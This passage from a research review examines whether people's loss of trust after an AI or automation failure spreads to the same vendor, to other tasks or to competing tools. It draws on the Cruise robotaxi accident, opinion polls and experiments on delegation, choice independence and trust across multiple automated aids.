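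The brand in Study 7 also differed from an AI company in that most participants apparently imagined its employees doing the calculations. Longoni and colleagues asked who had made the decisions, on a scale from 1 (algorithms) to 7 (people), and the average was 6.78 when the story blamed a person and 5.97 when it blamed a brand. The brand version was therefore close to a second story about human error. If the brand had been known for its AI, participants might have attributed the failure to its algorithm and expected the same from its competitors.

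Longoni and colleagues go further and argue that a scandal should spread only if people attribute it to something nonhuman. This is hard to accept because, in the burger and car research, scandals spread between companies run by people. Study 7 does not establish it either. Every group in that study read about a failure, so the 4.21 for another brand may or may not include spillover.

Together, the experiments suggest that people blame the company less but distrust other algorithms more when they attribute a failure to the algorithm rather than to the company's staff. Nobody has measured both reactions to the same failure. If the same failure produces both, a vendor that blames its model for an error may protect its own reputation while reducing trust in its competitors' models.

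### The Cruise accident

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows that people can blame a company for many different things after a single failure. Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in the city. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath, and she was seriously injured.

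The driver who fled and Cruise's system share the blame for the accident. The system's worst failure came after the impact. According to Cruise's posts, the car detected a collision and tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions but dangerous when someone is trapped under the vehicle. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Generalizing from one car to the rest of the fleet was justified because cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake.

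Cruise's account of the accident was a separate failure, and people were responsible for it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise said in a statement that the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Axios reports that the firm found poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" mentality, but no intent to deceive regulators. GM also blamed poor leadership, according to Welch (2024) in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. Even in this case, it is not obvious whether Cruise or GM should carry the failure. The legal scholar Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing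 about GM's.

A third reaction is to doubt other companies' robotaxis, and the two failures give different grounds for it. A competitor's car might also mishandle a collision its designers had not foreseen, but Cruise management's failure to fully inform regulators is weak evidence about how another company's cars drive. The accessibility–diagnosticity account would therefore predict that the dragging hurt the whole industry and the poor disclosure mostly hurt Cruise.

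De Freitas (2025) uses the accident as an example in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, which advises managers. He lists five attitudes that shape reactions to AI failures, and three of them fit this case. People tend to blame the AI first, which would explain why the robotaxi attracted so much attention even though a human driver had started the accident. They place more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do. And after one AI system fails, they lose trust in others. He also finds that people judge humanized AI more harshly, as they did the algorithm called Charles.

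Public comments on the accident don't cleanly separate anger at the accident from anger at Cruise's poor disclosure. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (2026), analyzed 433 comments under Cruise's posts on X between October 2023 and June 2024. About a third of the comments appeared on October 24, the day of the suspension, and another 28% on October 27. This timing is weak evidence that the disclosure angered people more than the accident did, because Cruise also posted most on October 24, which gave people more to comment on. Cruise also released the full video at around that time, so much of the public learned of the dragging and of Cruise's silence about it together.

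Some commenters praised Tesla or Waymo, a competing robotaxi company, as we would expect if people think in brands. Others thought driverless cars in general were not ready for city streets. Testa and colleagues' software classed 59% of all comments as positive and 21% as negative, but it relied on a dictionary of emotion words, which is unreliable for sarcasm. Many people who reply to a company's posts are also likely to be enthusiasts.

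### Opinion before and after

Americans' fear of driverless cars did not rise in the months after the accident, though it should have risen if the accident had turned them against all such cars. The motoring organization AAA regularly surveys American drivers about self-driving vehicles. According to the car news site Carscoops, 54% said they were afraid in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in January 2024, three months after the accident. The big increase came in early 2023, before the accident. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*, AAA's announcement of the 2024 results, nevertheless linked the public's safety concerns to recent incidents. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that a year later about 60% were afraid, and the share who would trust a self-driving vehicle had risen from 9% to 13%.

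The survey shows no sign that the Cruise accident had a large national effect. This is a problem for Wang and Laufer, who cite the accident as a technical failure that led to broader distrust of autonomous vehicles. However, fear might have fallen further without the accident, and many drivers outside California may never have heard of it.

In San Francisco, where people could see the cars every day, support grew. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls by GrowSF, a local political group. In September 2023, just before the accident, 44% of voters supported driverless passenger services in the city and 51% opposed them. In July 2025, 67% supported them and 29% opposed them. By then residents knew driverless cars mainly through Waymo, and the most common reason supporters gave was that the cars were safer than human drivers. In a companion article, *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025),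 GrowSF says that earlier incidents, particularly with Cruise, had contributed to skepticism.

People may have held the accident against Cruise alone, but the change fits equally well with a loss of trust in all robotaxis that faded as Waymo's cars performed well. GrowSF reports no poll from the months right after the accident, so we can't tell which happened. The group also campaigns in city politics, though its question was neutrally worded.

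National opinion moved the other way over a longer period. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on yearly surveys of roughly 2,000 drivers who said they understood at least something about vehicle automation. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis, buses and private cars declined, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. Trust in highly automated cars fell, and trust in driver-assistance systems grew. The foundation suggests that news of robotaxi crashes may have shaped these views, but it did not test this.

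The contrast between assistance and full automation is some evidence against the brand view. GM sold an assistance system called Super Cruise while it owned Cruise, so the same company offered both kinds of product. If drivers had mainly judged companies, trust in the two kinds might have moved together. But the survey had no questions about particular brands, so we can't tell whether GM's assistance system lost trust while those of other carmakers gained it.

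The Drive's *Most Americans wary of self-driving cars as trust in Tesla wanes* reports a *Forbes* survey in which 62% of respondents said recalls had made them lose confidence in Tesla's automation. Without the same figure for Tesla's competitors, we can't tell whether the recalls damaged trust in Tesla or in automated driving as a whole.

### Separating the vendor from the model

None of these studies compares how far a failure spreads within a vendor with how far it spreads between vendors. Longoni and colleagues asked about a different brand, Srinivasan and Abi asked about the brand that had failed, and neither asked about another product from the same company. The evidence on brands also comes from benefits, investments, hamburgers and cars, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

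An experiment could separate the effect of the brand from that of the model by varying them independently. Participants would check legal citations from an assistant sold by company A. Half would see it invent a case, and half would see only correct citations. Each participant would then estimate the accuracy of one of four assistants: the original, a different model from company A, the original model sold under company B's name, or a different model from company B. Each would rate only one because people who rate all four side by side may feel they ought to give different answers.

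For each assistant, the effect of the failure is the difference between the two groups' estimates. Suppose that the invented case lowers expected accuracy by these amounts:

| | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8 points | 6 points |
| Company B | 3 points | 2 points |

Changing the model but keeping the brand would reduce the original eight-point loss by only two points, while changing the brand but keeping the model would reduce it by five. Participants would be generalizing more by brand than by model, though an assistant that shared neither with the one that failed would still lose two points. If the fault lay in the model, people would be too suspicious of company A's other model and too trusting of the faulty model under company B's name.

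The researchers should tell only some participants which model each assistant runs. The others would know little more than the brand, like someone whose chatbot chooses a model automatically. If the informed participants judged the assistants by model instead, that would suggest people rely on brands because they lack information rather than because of a settled way of thinking. Another group could read that company A had known about the invented cases and kept quiet. If the Cruise accident is a guide, this should lower trust in both of company A's assistants and have little effect on trust in company B's.

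Using invented companies would keep participants' existing opinions from affecting the comparison, but it would also leave out the reputations that make brands matter. Researchers using real companies would need to measure how firm each participant's opinion already was, as Biswas and colleagues did, because someone may know ChatGPT well and its competitors hardly at all.

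## The view that people judge a whole system across all its tasks

On this view, people form one impression of an AI system and apply it to everything the system does, so an error in one task should lower their trust in its work on other tasks, even unrelated ones. In the law office, a fifth colleague might see the invented citation and stop using the chatbot for letters and summaries as well, but keep using a translation tool from another company. In Lee and See's terms, this colleague's trust has low functional specificity.

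Chatbots make it easy to judge a whole system across all its tasks. A chatbot usually has one name, one text box and one style of writing, whether the user wants help with grammar or with planning a holiday. Nothing on the screen shows when the user moves from a task the chatbot does well to one it does badly.

People also use their single impression of a system to judge it on tasks they haven't tried. Someone who has often used a chatbot for grammar, but never for travel, may have only its grammar corrections as evidence of how good its first itinerary will be. This can lead to too much trust. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to fix an essay's grammar and then, without hesitation, trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city.

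### One assistant, three tasks

The most detailed test of this view is the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which the simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. The 240 participants in the United States did the tasks in random order and answered ten questions in each, for a total of 7,200 trials. After every question, they saw both the assistant's answer and the correct one, so they could tell how accurate it was.

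The researchers compared participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task with their beliefs at the start of the next, before it had answered anything. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next. The estimate was 4.3 points in a simpler model that accounted less for differences between people.

The next task had surprisingly little effect on participants' starting beliefs. Once the researchers had adjusted for the previous belief, the averages for the three tasks were within about three points of one another, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants apparently had no strong idea of what the assistant would be good at, so a general impression could have a large influence on what they expected.

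Participants' beliefs seem to have moved part of the way back toward a common level between tasks. Those whose second task was grammar had just seen the assistant do one of its two better tasks, and they started the second task about 3 points below where they had ended the first. Those whose second task was questions about images had just seen one of its two worse tasks, and they started about 6 points above where they had ended the first.

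Participants learned at only about half the Bayesian rate within each task, so a mistaken starting belief could last a long time. Suppose a user expects an assistant to get 80% of grammar-checking questions right, and holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on ten answers. The assistant then gets only three of ten questions right. Bayesian updating would lower the user's estimate to 55% (11 of 20). At half that rate, the estimate would still be about 68%, more than double the assistant's actual accuracy of 30%.

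### Carry-over or optimism

Beliefs in successive tasks can be linked even if people carry nothing from one task to the next. Suppose Ana generally trusts machines and Ben doesn't, and neither of them treats performance on one task as evidence about another. Ana will tend to start and end each task with a higher belief than Ben. Across many people like Ana and Ben, high ending beliefs on one task will go with high starting beliefs on the next, which is the same pattern that carry-over would produce.

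Participants differed in their general willingness to trust automation, which a questionnaire measured on a scale from 1 to 5 before the tasks. Each extra point on the questionnaire went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Two people who were two points apart on the questionnaire would therefore start about 17 points apart in every task, whatever the assistant had done before.

Biswas and colleagues adjusted for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking hard, to check whether personal differences could explain the carry-over. The estimate stayed at 3 points. But they did not adjust for willingness to trust automation, the trait that most strongly predicted starting beliefs.

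In an appendix, the researchers report a stricter check that compares each person only with themselves. It tests, for example, whether Ana starts a task with a higher belief than usual after ending the previous task with a higher belief than usual. A 10-point difference in ending beliefs predicted a difference of only 0.4 points in the next starting belief, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers do not discuss this result in the main text, but it suggests that much of the 3-point figure could reflect how optimistic each person generally is.

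But the stricter check is also biased, because it uses only two transitions per person. Suppose Ana starts her second task in an unusually hopeful mood. Her beliefs change slowly, so she will probably end that task with a higher belief too. If the mood has passed by the third task, she will start it at her normal level. The calculation then pairs a rise in her ending belief with a fall in her starting belief, which lowers the estimate even if she carries some of her experience forward. The true figure is therefore probably higher than 0.4 points.

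The assistant's actual accuracy provides a better test because the tasks came in random order, so optimists and pessimists were equally likely to have just seen it perform well. The reported results seem to conflict. An extra 10 points of accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.2 points in one model, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.9 points in another, which was.

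The models differ in whether they also include the participant's belief at the end of the previous task. In their results section, Biswas and colleagues write that the model with the insignificant result replaces that belief with actual accuracy, but the table in their appendix shows that it includes both. Accuracy can influence the next task only if participants notice it, and what they notice should show up in their ending belief. Holding that belief constant therefore removes most of the effect the model is meant to measure. The model with accuracy alone is the right one for testing whether performance carries over at all.

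In that model, people who came to travel planning from the questions about images (90% accuracy) would start about 5 points higher than people who came from grammar (30%). Stable optimism cannot explain this difference. The difference could partly reflect the tasks themselves, since the assistant's accuracy was always lowest in grammar and highest in the questions about images. The model also doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from failures lowering beliefs and how much from successes raising them.

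A rough calculation suggests that 5 points is about a third of what people had learned. After ten questions, the user with a firm 80% belief, updating at half the Bayesian rate, would put the assistant's accuracy at about 68% if it got three right and about 83% if it got nine right, a gap of 15 points. Other starting beliefs would give other fractions, but a third is close to the original estimate of 3 points in 10.

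So stable optimism probably accounts for part of the link between beliefs, but people also seem to carry over some of what they have just seen. The experiment is better evidence that they do this than of how much they do it.

The effect on reliance was probably small. Participants who believed more strongly in the assistant delegated more questions to it, but Biswas and colleagues estimate that someone who would otherwise delegate half of the questions would delegate about 52% after a 5-point rise in belief. Their results support a moderate version of the view, in which experience with one task slightly changes what people expect of the next.

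### Confident errors in math and trivia

Another way to rule out stable optimism is to follow the same people before and after a system starts making errors, as *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) did. Participants saw 60 questions one after another, each with a simulated AI system's answer and the system's confidence as a percentage. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the answer was right and won or lost the money.

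The researchers invented questions with missing information, so nobody could know or look up the answers. The main guide was therefore the system's confidence figure. This was normally useful, because the system gave right answers with 45–85% confidence and wrong answers with 20–55%. During a planned run of errors, however, it gave wrong answers with 70–100% confidence.

To test for spillover, the researchers mixed math and trivia questions. The system's confident errors were all in math for 31 participants and all in trivia for another 31. After the errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question the system had got wrong and by 0.53 cents, or 56% as much, on the other kind. Both drops were statistically significant.

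This is a larger share than in the three-task experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants bet on their own judgment of each answer, and they could also win by correctly betting that the system was wrong. A smaller bet therefore shows that they were less sure when to believe the system, not necessarily that they expected more errors. Distrust of the confidence figures may have spread from math to trivia. That would be sensible, since a system that reports 90% confidence in a wrong sum gives people a reason to doubt its other percentages.

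Losing money may also have made participants more careful with every bet, whatever they thought of the system. The experiment had no comparison group that lost the same amount for some other reason, so it can't separate this caution from distrust of the system. The passage of time is a less likely explanation for the drop, because in a related experiment, people who saw no confident errors began to bet more as they went along.

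After the system made errors on one kind of question, the participants bet an average of 5.0 cents on that kind and 5.4 cents on the other. The gap is small but statistically significant, so they drew some distinction between math and trivia even as they became more cautious about both.

Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that one product may run several models, so a user who distrusts its trivia answers because of its math errors may also be unknowingly judging one model by another's mistakes.

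### Choice independence

Some of this behavior violates choice independence, the economic principle that a system's performance on one task should not affect whether people use it for an unrelated task. The principle comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

In its original form, the principle concerns gambles. If someone prefers gamble X to gamble Y, then mixing the same third gamble, Z, into both should not change the preference:

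If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and pX + (1 − p)Z means getting X with probability p and Z otherwise. For example, suppose a farmer forecasts both wheat and barley, and a coin toss decides which forecast earns a bonus. If the farmer would rather use an AI forecast than their own when the wheat forecast counts, they should choose the AI for wheat however well or badly it forecasts barley, because the choice for wheat makes no difference if the coin picks barley.

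Psychologists and economists have long known that people sometimes violate this principle when choosing between gambles. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) applied it to delegation by treating a person's own forecast and an AI system's forecast as two gambles to choose between. They add the condition that performance on one task must carry no information about performance on the other. This condition matters a great deal outside the laboratory. Whether real AI systems meet it, and whether it would be rational to judge a system afresh on each task, depends on how closely the system's abilities on different tasks are correlated.

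### Two crops

Erlei and colleagues asked 611 people in the United States and Britain to play a farmer with two fictional crops. Participants had to predict how much water each crop needed from the day's sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For the easy crop, they received a useful hint to ignore temperature and concentrate on wind. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves. They could delegate either prediction to a simulated AI system, which was a formula with errors added in some versions.

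Everyone saw 20 examples of the AI's predictions for each crop alongside the true amounts, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they received no feedback and chose separately for each crop whether to delegate. Each prediction earned 35 coins, minus one coin for each unit of error.

Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. Others had one that was just as good for one crop but made systematic errors for the other. If people followed choice independence, both groups would delegate equally often for the crop that both AIs predicted well. The table shows how often each group delegated for that crop.

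| Crop that participants could delegate | AI's errors on the other crop | Delegated when AI was good at both | Delegated when AI erred on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Large, about half the time | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Moderate, every time | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Large, about half the time | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Moderate, every time | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop reduced delegation for the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both versions. Both differences were significant in a simple comparison of averages. When the errors were moderate, however, the effect narrowly missed significance in the basic regression and became significant only after adjustment for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers.

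These participants gave up money by relying on themselves. Their own predictions for the easy crop were off by 8 or 9 units on average, while the AI's were off by about 3. Each time they chose not to delegate, they could expect to lose about 6 coins, or roughly 40 pence if that round decided their bonus.

This is a stronger test of the whole-system view than the three-task experiment in one respect. Biswas and colleagues measured participants' starting beliefs before they had seen the assistant attempt the new task, when they had little else to go on. The farmers had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the crop in question, so its record on the other crop should have mattered very little, even to someone who thought the two were related.

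However, the two crops were quite similar. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered only whether the AI was good at predicting irrigation. Those participants would have been generalizing between two closely related tasks, which is a smaller step than generalizing from grammar to travel. We can't tell from this result whether errors in predicting irrigation would have put participants off using the same AI to write a letter.

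### When errors increased delegation

The results for the hard crop fit the view less well. Large errors on the easy crop did not significantly change how often people delegated the hard one. Moderate errors raised delegation by 11 points, which the researchers had not expected.

Part of the explanation may be that participants were better able to predict the easy crop themselves. Only 5% said they had no confidence in their own predictions for it, compared with 25% for the hard crop. After a slight loss of trust, a farmer who can predict a crop fairly well may stop delegating, but one who has no idea how to predict it will probably continue. This could explain why the effect was weak for the hard crop, but not why it reversed.

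The reversal may have come from the sharp contrast in the AI's accuracy on the two crops. In that version of the experiment, random variation affected the crops' water needs in only about one round in five, so the AI was exactly right about the hard crop most of the time but always wrong by at least ten units about the easy one. Participants may have concluded that the AI specialized in the hard crop. They reported more confidence in its predictions for that crop than did people whose AI was good at both.

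Even so, they rated this AI as less trustworthy and reliable overall. They seem to have thought worse of the system as a whole but better of its work on one task, and to have relied on their view of the task when deciding whether to delegate. A questionnaire about the system would have suggested that errors on the easy crop had lowered their opinion of its other work, but their choices suggested the opposite.

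When the AI made moderate errors on the hard crop, the opposite happened with the easy one. Participants delegated the easy crop less, although their estimates of the AI's accuracy on it did not change significantly. A general impression of a system may therefore affect whether people use it for a task without changing how accurate they think it is at that task. If so, telling users the system's accuracy for each task might correct their beliefs but not fully restore their use of it.

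### Writing in Spanish and English

The experiments described so far used simulated systems and artificial problems. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, tested choice independence with a real language model and a more familiar task. They asked 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote the English advertisement first, and half the Spanish one.

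Writers could ask the writing assistant to draft new text, continue a sentence or rewrite a passage more persuasively. The assistant ran on the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The model was weaker in Spanish on some tasks, scoring 75% in English and 43% in Spanish on a test of following instructions, but it recognized paraphrases about equally well in both languages.

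Writers who used the Spanish assistant first used the English one much less. The 16 who started in English asked for an English draft 28 times, while the 16 who started in Spanish asked 10 times, or 64% less often (p = 0.04). Fewer writers in the Spanish-first group tried the drafting feature at all, so repeated requests from dissatisfied writers in the English-first group don't fully explain the difference.

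The final advertisements showed a similar pattern. English texts by people who had started in English were about 15% more similar to the assistant's suggestions than English texts by people who had started in Spanish. For Spanish texts, the order of languages made almost no difference to this similarity.

Writers asked for more Spanish drafts if they had already used the assistant in English (p = 0.017), so experience with English also seemed to encourage use in Spanish. This helps to rule out tiredness, which should have changed use in the same direction in whichever language came second. Instead, compared with writers who started in the same language, those who did English second used the assistant less in English, while those who did Spanish second used it more in Spanish.

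But the same pattern would appear if the English-first group contained more people who liked using AI. That group asked for more drafts in both languages, and the Spanish-first group asked for fewer in both. With only 16 people in each group, a few enthusiasts could make a large difference. The two significant results also come from the same 32 people, so the Spanish result does not independently confirm the English one. The three-task experiment had a similar problem in separating carry-over from personal optimism, but here the optimists might have ended up in one group by chance.

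The researchers could have checked for this by recording how much each writer used AI in a shared practice task before the groups began in different languages. They acknowledge that the sample was small because bilingual writers were hard to recruit. The 64% drop therefore suggests that spillover can occur with a real writing tool, but it is not a reliable estimate of how large the effect usually is.

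The order in which writers used the languages also didn't visibly affect the quality of their work. Biswas and colleagues showed the advertisements to other people, who could donate some of a £1.50 payment to the charity. Average donations were about the same whichever language the writer had used first. Short charity appeals may be a poor test of quality, though, since donations hardly varied between texts written by people, by AI and by both together.

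### Judging unfamiliar work by familiar work

In many real tasks, users cannot tell whether an answer is right. An employment lawyer can spot a chatbot's mistakes about unfair dismissal but not about shipping insurance. The natural solution is to test the chatbot on employment law and assume that it is about as good on shipping insurance.

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked participants to classify familiar and unfamiliar material with an AI's help. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, participants adjusted their trust in the AI on unfamiliar material to match how it performed on familiar material.

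This suggests that people may judge a whole system for reasons that have little to do with careless thinking. The farmers could see the AI's record on both crops, so they didn't need to judge one by the other. Someone working with unfamiliar material has no such record, and the system's performance on familiar material may be the best evidence they have. How useful that evidence is depends on whether the system is about equally good at both. A chatbot that is excellent on employment law and poor on shipping insurance would pass the lawyer's test, then mislead them on shipping insurance, where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

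The same reasoning predicts that people will rely less on a general impression once they can judge a task directly. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 university students, fits this prediction. The students trusted ChatGPT to summarize, write code and find information, but not to cite references. If they had applied one opinion of ChatGPT to every task, they should have trusted its summaries and its citations about equally.

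The students may have learned about false citations from their own work, from teachers or from the news, whereas most of the experiments gave people less than an hour with an unfamiliar system. A student who trusts ChatGPT's summaries but distrusts its citations could still rely on a general impression of it when first trying it on something new, such as planning a trip.

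## The view that people can judge each tool or function separately

On this view, people judge each tool, or each function of a tool, by its own record, so a failure lowers trust only in the part that failed. After the invented citation, a lawyer might stop asking that chatbot for case law but keep using it for summaries. The lawyer might also use a competitor's chatbot for case law and trust it as much as before.

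To judge tools separately, people have to notice that one is worse than another and keep the worse tool's failures from lowering their opinion of the better one. Suppose an error by chatbot A lowers someone's trust in A from 80% to 50%, and their trust in chatbot B from 80% to 70%. They can tell the two apart, but A's error has still reduced their trust in B. Researchers have often found that people can tell tools apart, but less often that people judge each tool independently.

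### Pumps in a pasteurization plant

The strongest evidence that people judge tools separately comes from experiments in the 1990s, in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could control its equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Muir and Moray (1996) reported two of these experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II*. When operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less. But their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant, or to other systems.

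For example, suppose an automatic pump controls the flow of liquid and displays the flow rate. An operator who notices it pumping too slowly would also doubt its display, but would trust a separate automatic heater as much as before.

Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced the operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. They used the automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it.

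Lee and Moray also found, in 1992 and 1994, that trust in one subsystem of a simulated plant could change without a change in trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes the plant as having three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed while the others worked perfectly.

These results are more consistent with the evidence on carry-over within one assistant than they first appear. If a chatbot is like a pump and its tasks are like the pump's functions, a grammar error should reduce trust in the same chatbot's travel plans but not in a competitor's chatbot. The analogy is loose, though, because two chatbots do the same job in much the same way, whereas a pump and a heater do visibly different jobs.

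### One bad gauge among several

Later experiments with several similar aids mostly found that distrust did spread from one aid to the others. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, in which people trust each automated aid according to its own reliability, from system-wide trust, in which they treat the aids as a single unit. To test which describes people better, experimenters make one of several aids unreliable and check whether people become less willing to follow the reliable ones.

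In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants watch two gauges for faults during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid with its own level of reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than evaluate each aid independently. Their journal article on this question, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), used aids that were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time.

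Someone who averages the reliability of a perfect aid and one that is right 75% of the time will expect each to be right about 88% of the time. They will then waste effort checking the perfect aid and follow the unreliable one too often.

With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, so participants had some reason to think badly of the whole. Later experiments made it a smaller part of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 experiment by Rice and Geels in which three of the four aids were perfect. Participants did not fly a drone, and the unreliable aid missed faults instead of raising false alarms. Its errors still affected how people treated the other aids.

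Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, increased the number of gauges to eight. In the unreliable condition, one aid was right 70% of the time. If the other seven were perfect, someone who averaged all eight would expect each to be right about 96% of the time, so averaging should have reduced trust in the good aids only slightly. The researchers nevertheless found that distrust spread, and more so after false alarms than after misses.

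Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, looked more closely at this difference, also with eight gauges, one with a 70% reliable aid and seven with 100% reliable aids. They measured compliance, which is acting when an aid warns of a fault, and reliance in a narrow sense, which is leaving things alone when an aid reports no fault. False alarms by the unreliable aid reduced both compliance and reliance for the perfect aids more than misses did, although one might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

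False alarms may reduce trust in other aids more than misses do because they are easier to notice. An operator who responds to a warning and finds a normal gauge knows the aid was wrong, but one who trusts a silent aid may never see the fault it missed. If so, a chatbot that invents a court decision should reduce trust in other chatbots more than one that fails to mention a real decision, though nobody has tested this with chatbots.

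### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

The gauges looked alike and did the same job, which may have encouraged participants to group them. Rice and colleagues used two imagined journeys to test whether distrust also spreads between different devices. In one, 94 Americans imagined a commercial flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and the rest read about a flight without this failure. All rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. Everyone rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

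Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread to the devices that had not failed. But their main statistical tests combined those devices with the oxygen masks, which had failed. A large enough fall in trust in the masks could lower the average for all five devices even if trust in the other four did not change. The tests also showed that trust fell by different amounts for different devices, so participants did distinguish between them to some extent.

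Some loss of trust in the other devices would also be reasonable. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop by mistake might wonder how well the airline maintains the rest of the plane, and a driver might have the same doubt about a rental car with a faulty fuel light. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, participants could judge each aid by its own performance.

In the same study, people who said they felt more negative when automated devices failed lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. This attitude explained 21% of the variation in that loss in the plane scenario and 18% in the car scenario. Age, gender, income and self-rated knowledge of automation did not predict the loss.

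This result may be weaker evidence about generalization than it seems. Nobody rated the devices both before and after the failure, so the researchers calculated each person's loss of trust by subtracting their rating from the average in the group that read about no failure. Someone who had always distrusted power steering would therefore seem to have lost a lot of trust in it because of the fuel light.

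### A technician's errors and the AI that caught them

A September 2026 study by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues is more favorable to separate judgment. They tested whether a human expert's errors affect trust in the AI that supports the expert. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. The technician made either two errors or none, and every video ended with a satisfactory scan. In one version, the technician checked the work in a reference book. In the others, a simulated AI assistant checked it, either automatically or when the technician asked.

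The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the expert again. Among the 219 participants who saw an AI, the errors had no statistically significant effect on trust in the AI or in the expert-AI team.

This is only a mild test, because the AI in the medical study made no mistakes and always gave correct guidance when the technician erred. A patient who has just watched an AI catch two errors has no obvious reason to trust it less. A case in which the AI erred and the technician caught it would be closer to the invented citation. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether errors affected trust in the human more than trust in the AI. A significant result for one and a nonsignificant result for the other don't establish that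 the effects differed.

Participants in the medical study did not judge the technician entirely separately from the AI, either. They rated the technician's expertise at about 5.7 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically and 4.6 when the technician used the reference book, so the AI's presence seems to have improved their opinion of the technician. The advising data showed no such effect.

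### Choosing quiz teammates

Language-model users can also learn which AI systems are better when they have several to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players who teamed up with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. Programmers built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

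The players knew the agents only by nicknames, such as RodeRunner and Magicarp, and had no information about their past performance. Before each round, the teams took turns choosing two agents each, and no two teams could choose the same agent. If players had seen all AI agents as alike, the order in which they chose the agents would have had little to do with how good the agents were.

The teams tended to choose the better agents first. At the in-person tournament, the correlation between the agents' draft ratings and the points they earned was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. At the online tournament it was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents. The in-person teams talked more among themselves about the agents, so some may have learned from others' experience rather than their own.

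Players could also silence an agent in the part of the game where humans and agents raced to answer, and their choices depended on both the agent and the task. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team silenced it. Teams also silenced agents up to 30% more on subjects that were hard for the AI, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let agents answer on subjects the agents did well on, such as literature and military history.

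The teams were less good at timing. They silenced agents at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their agents active throughout.

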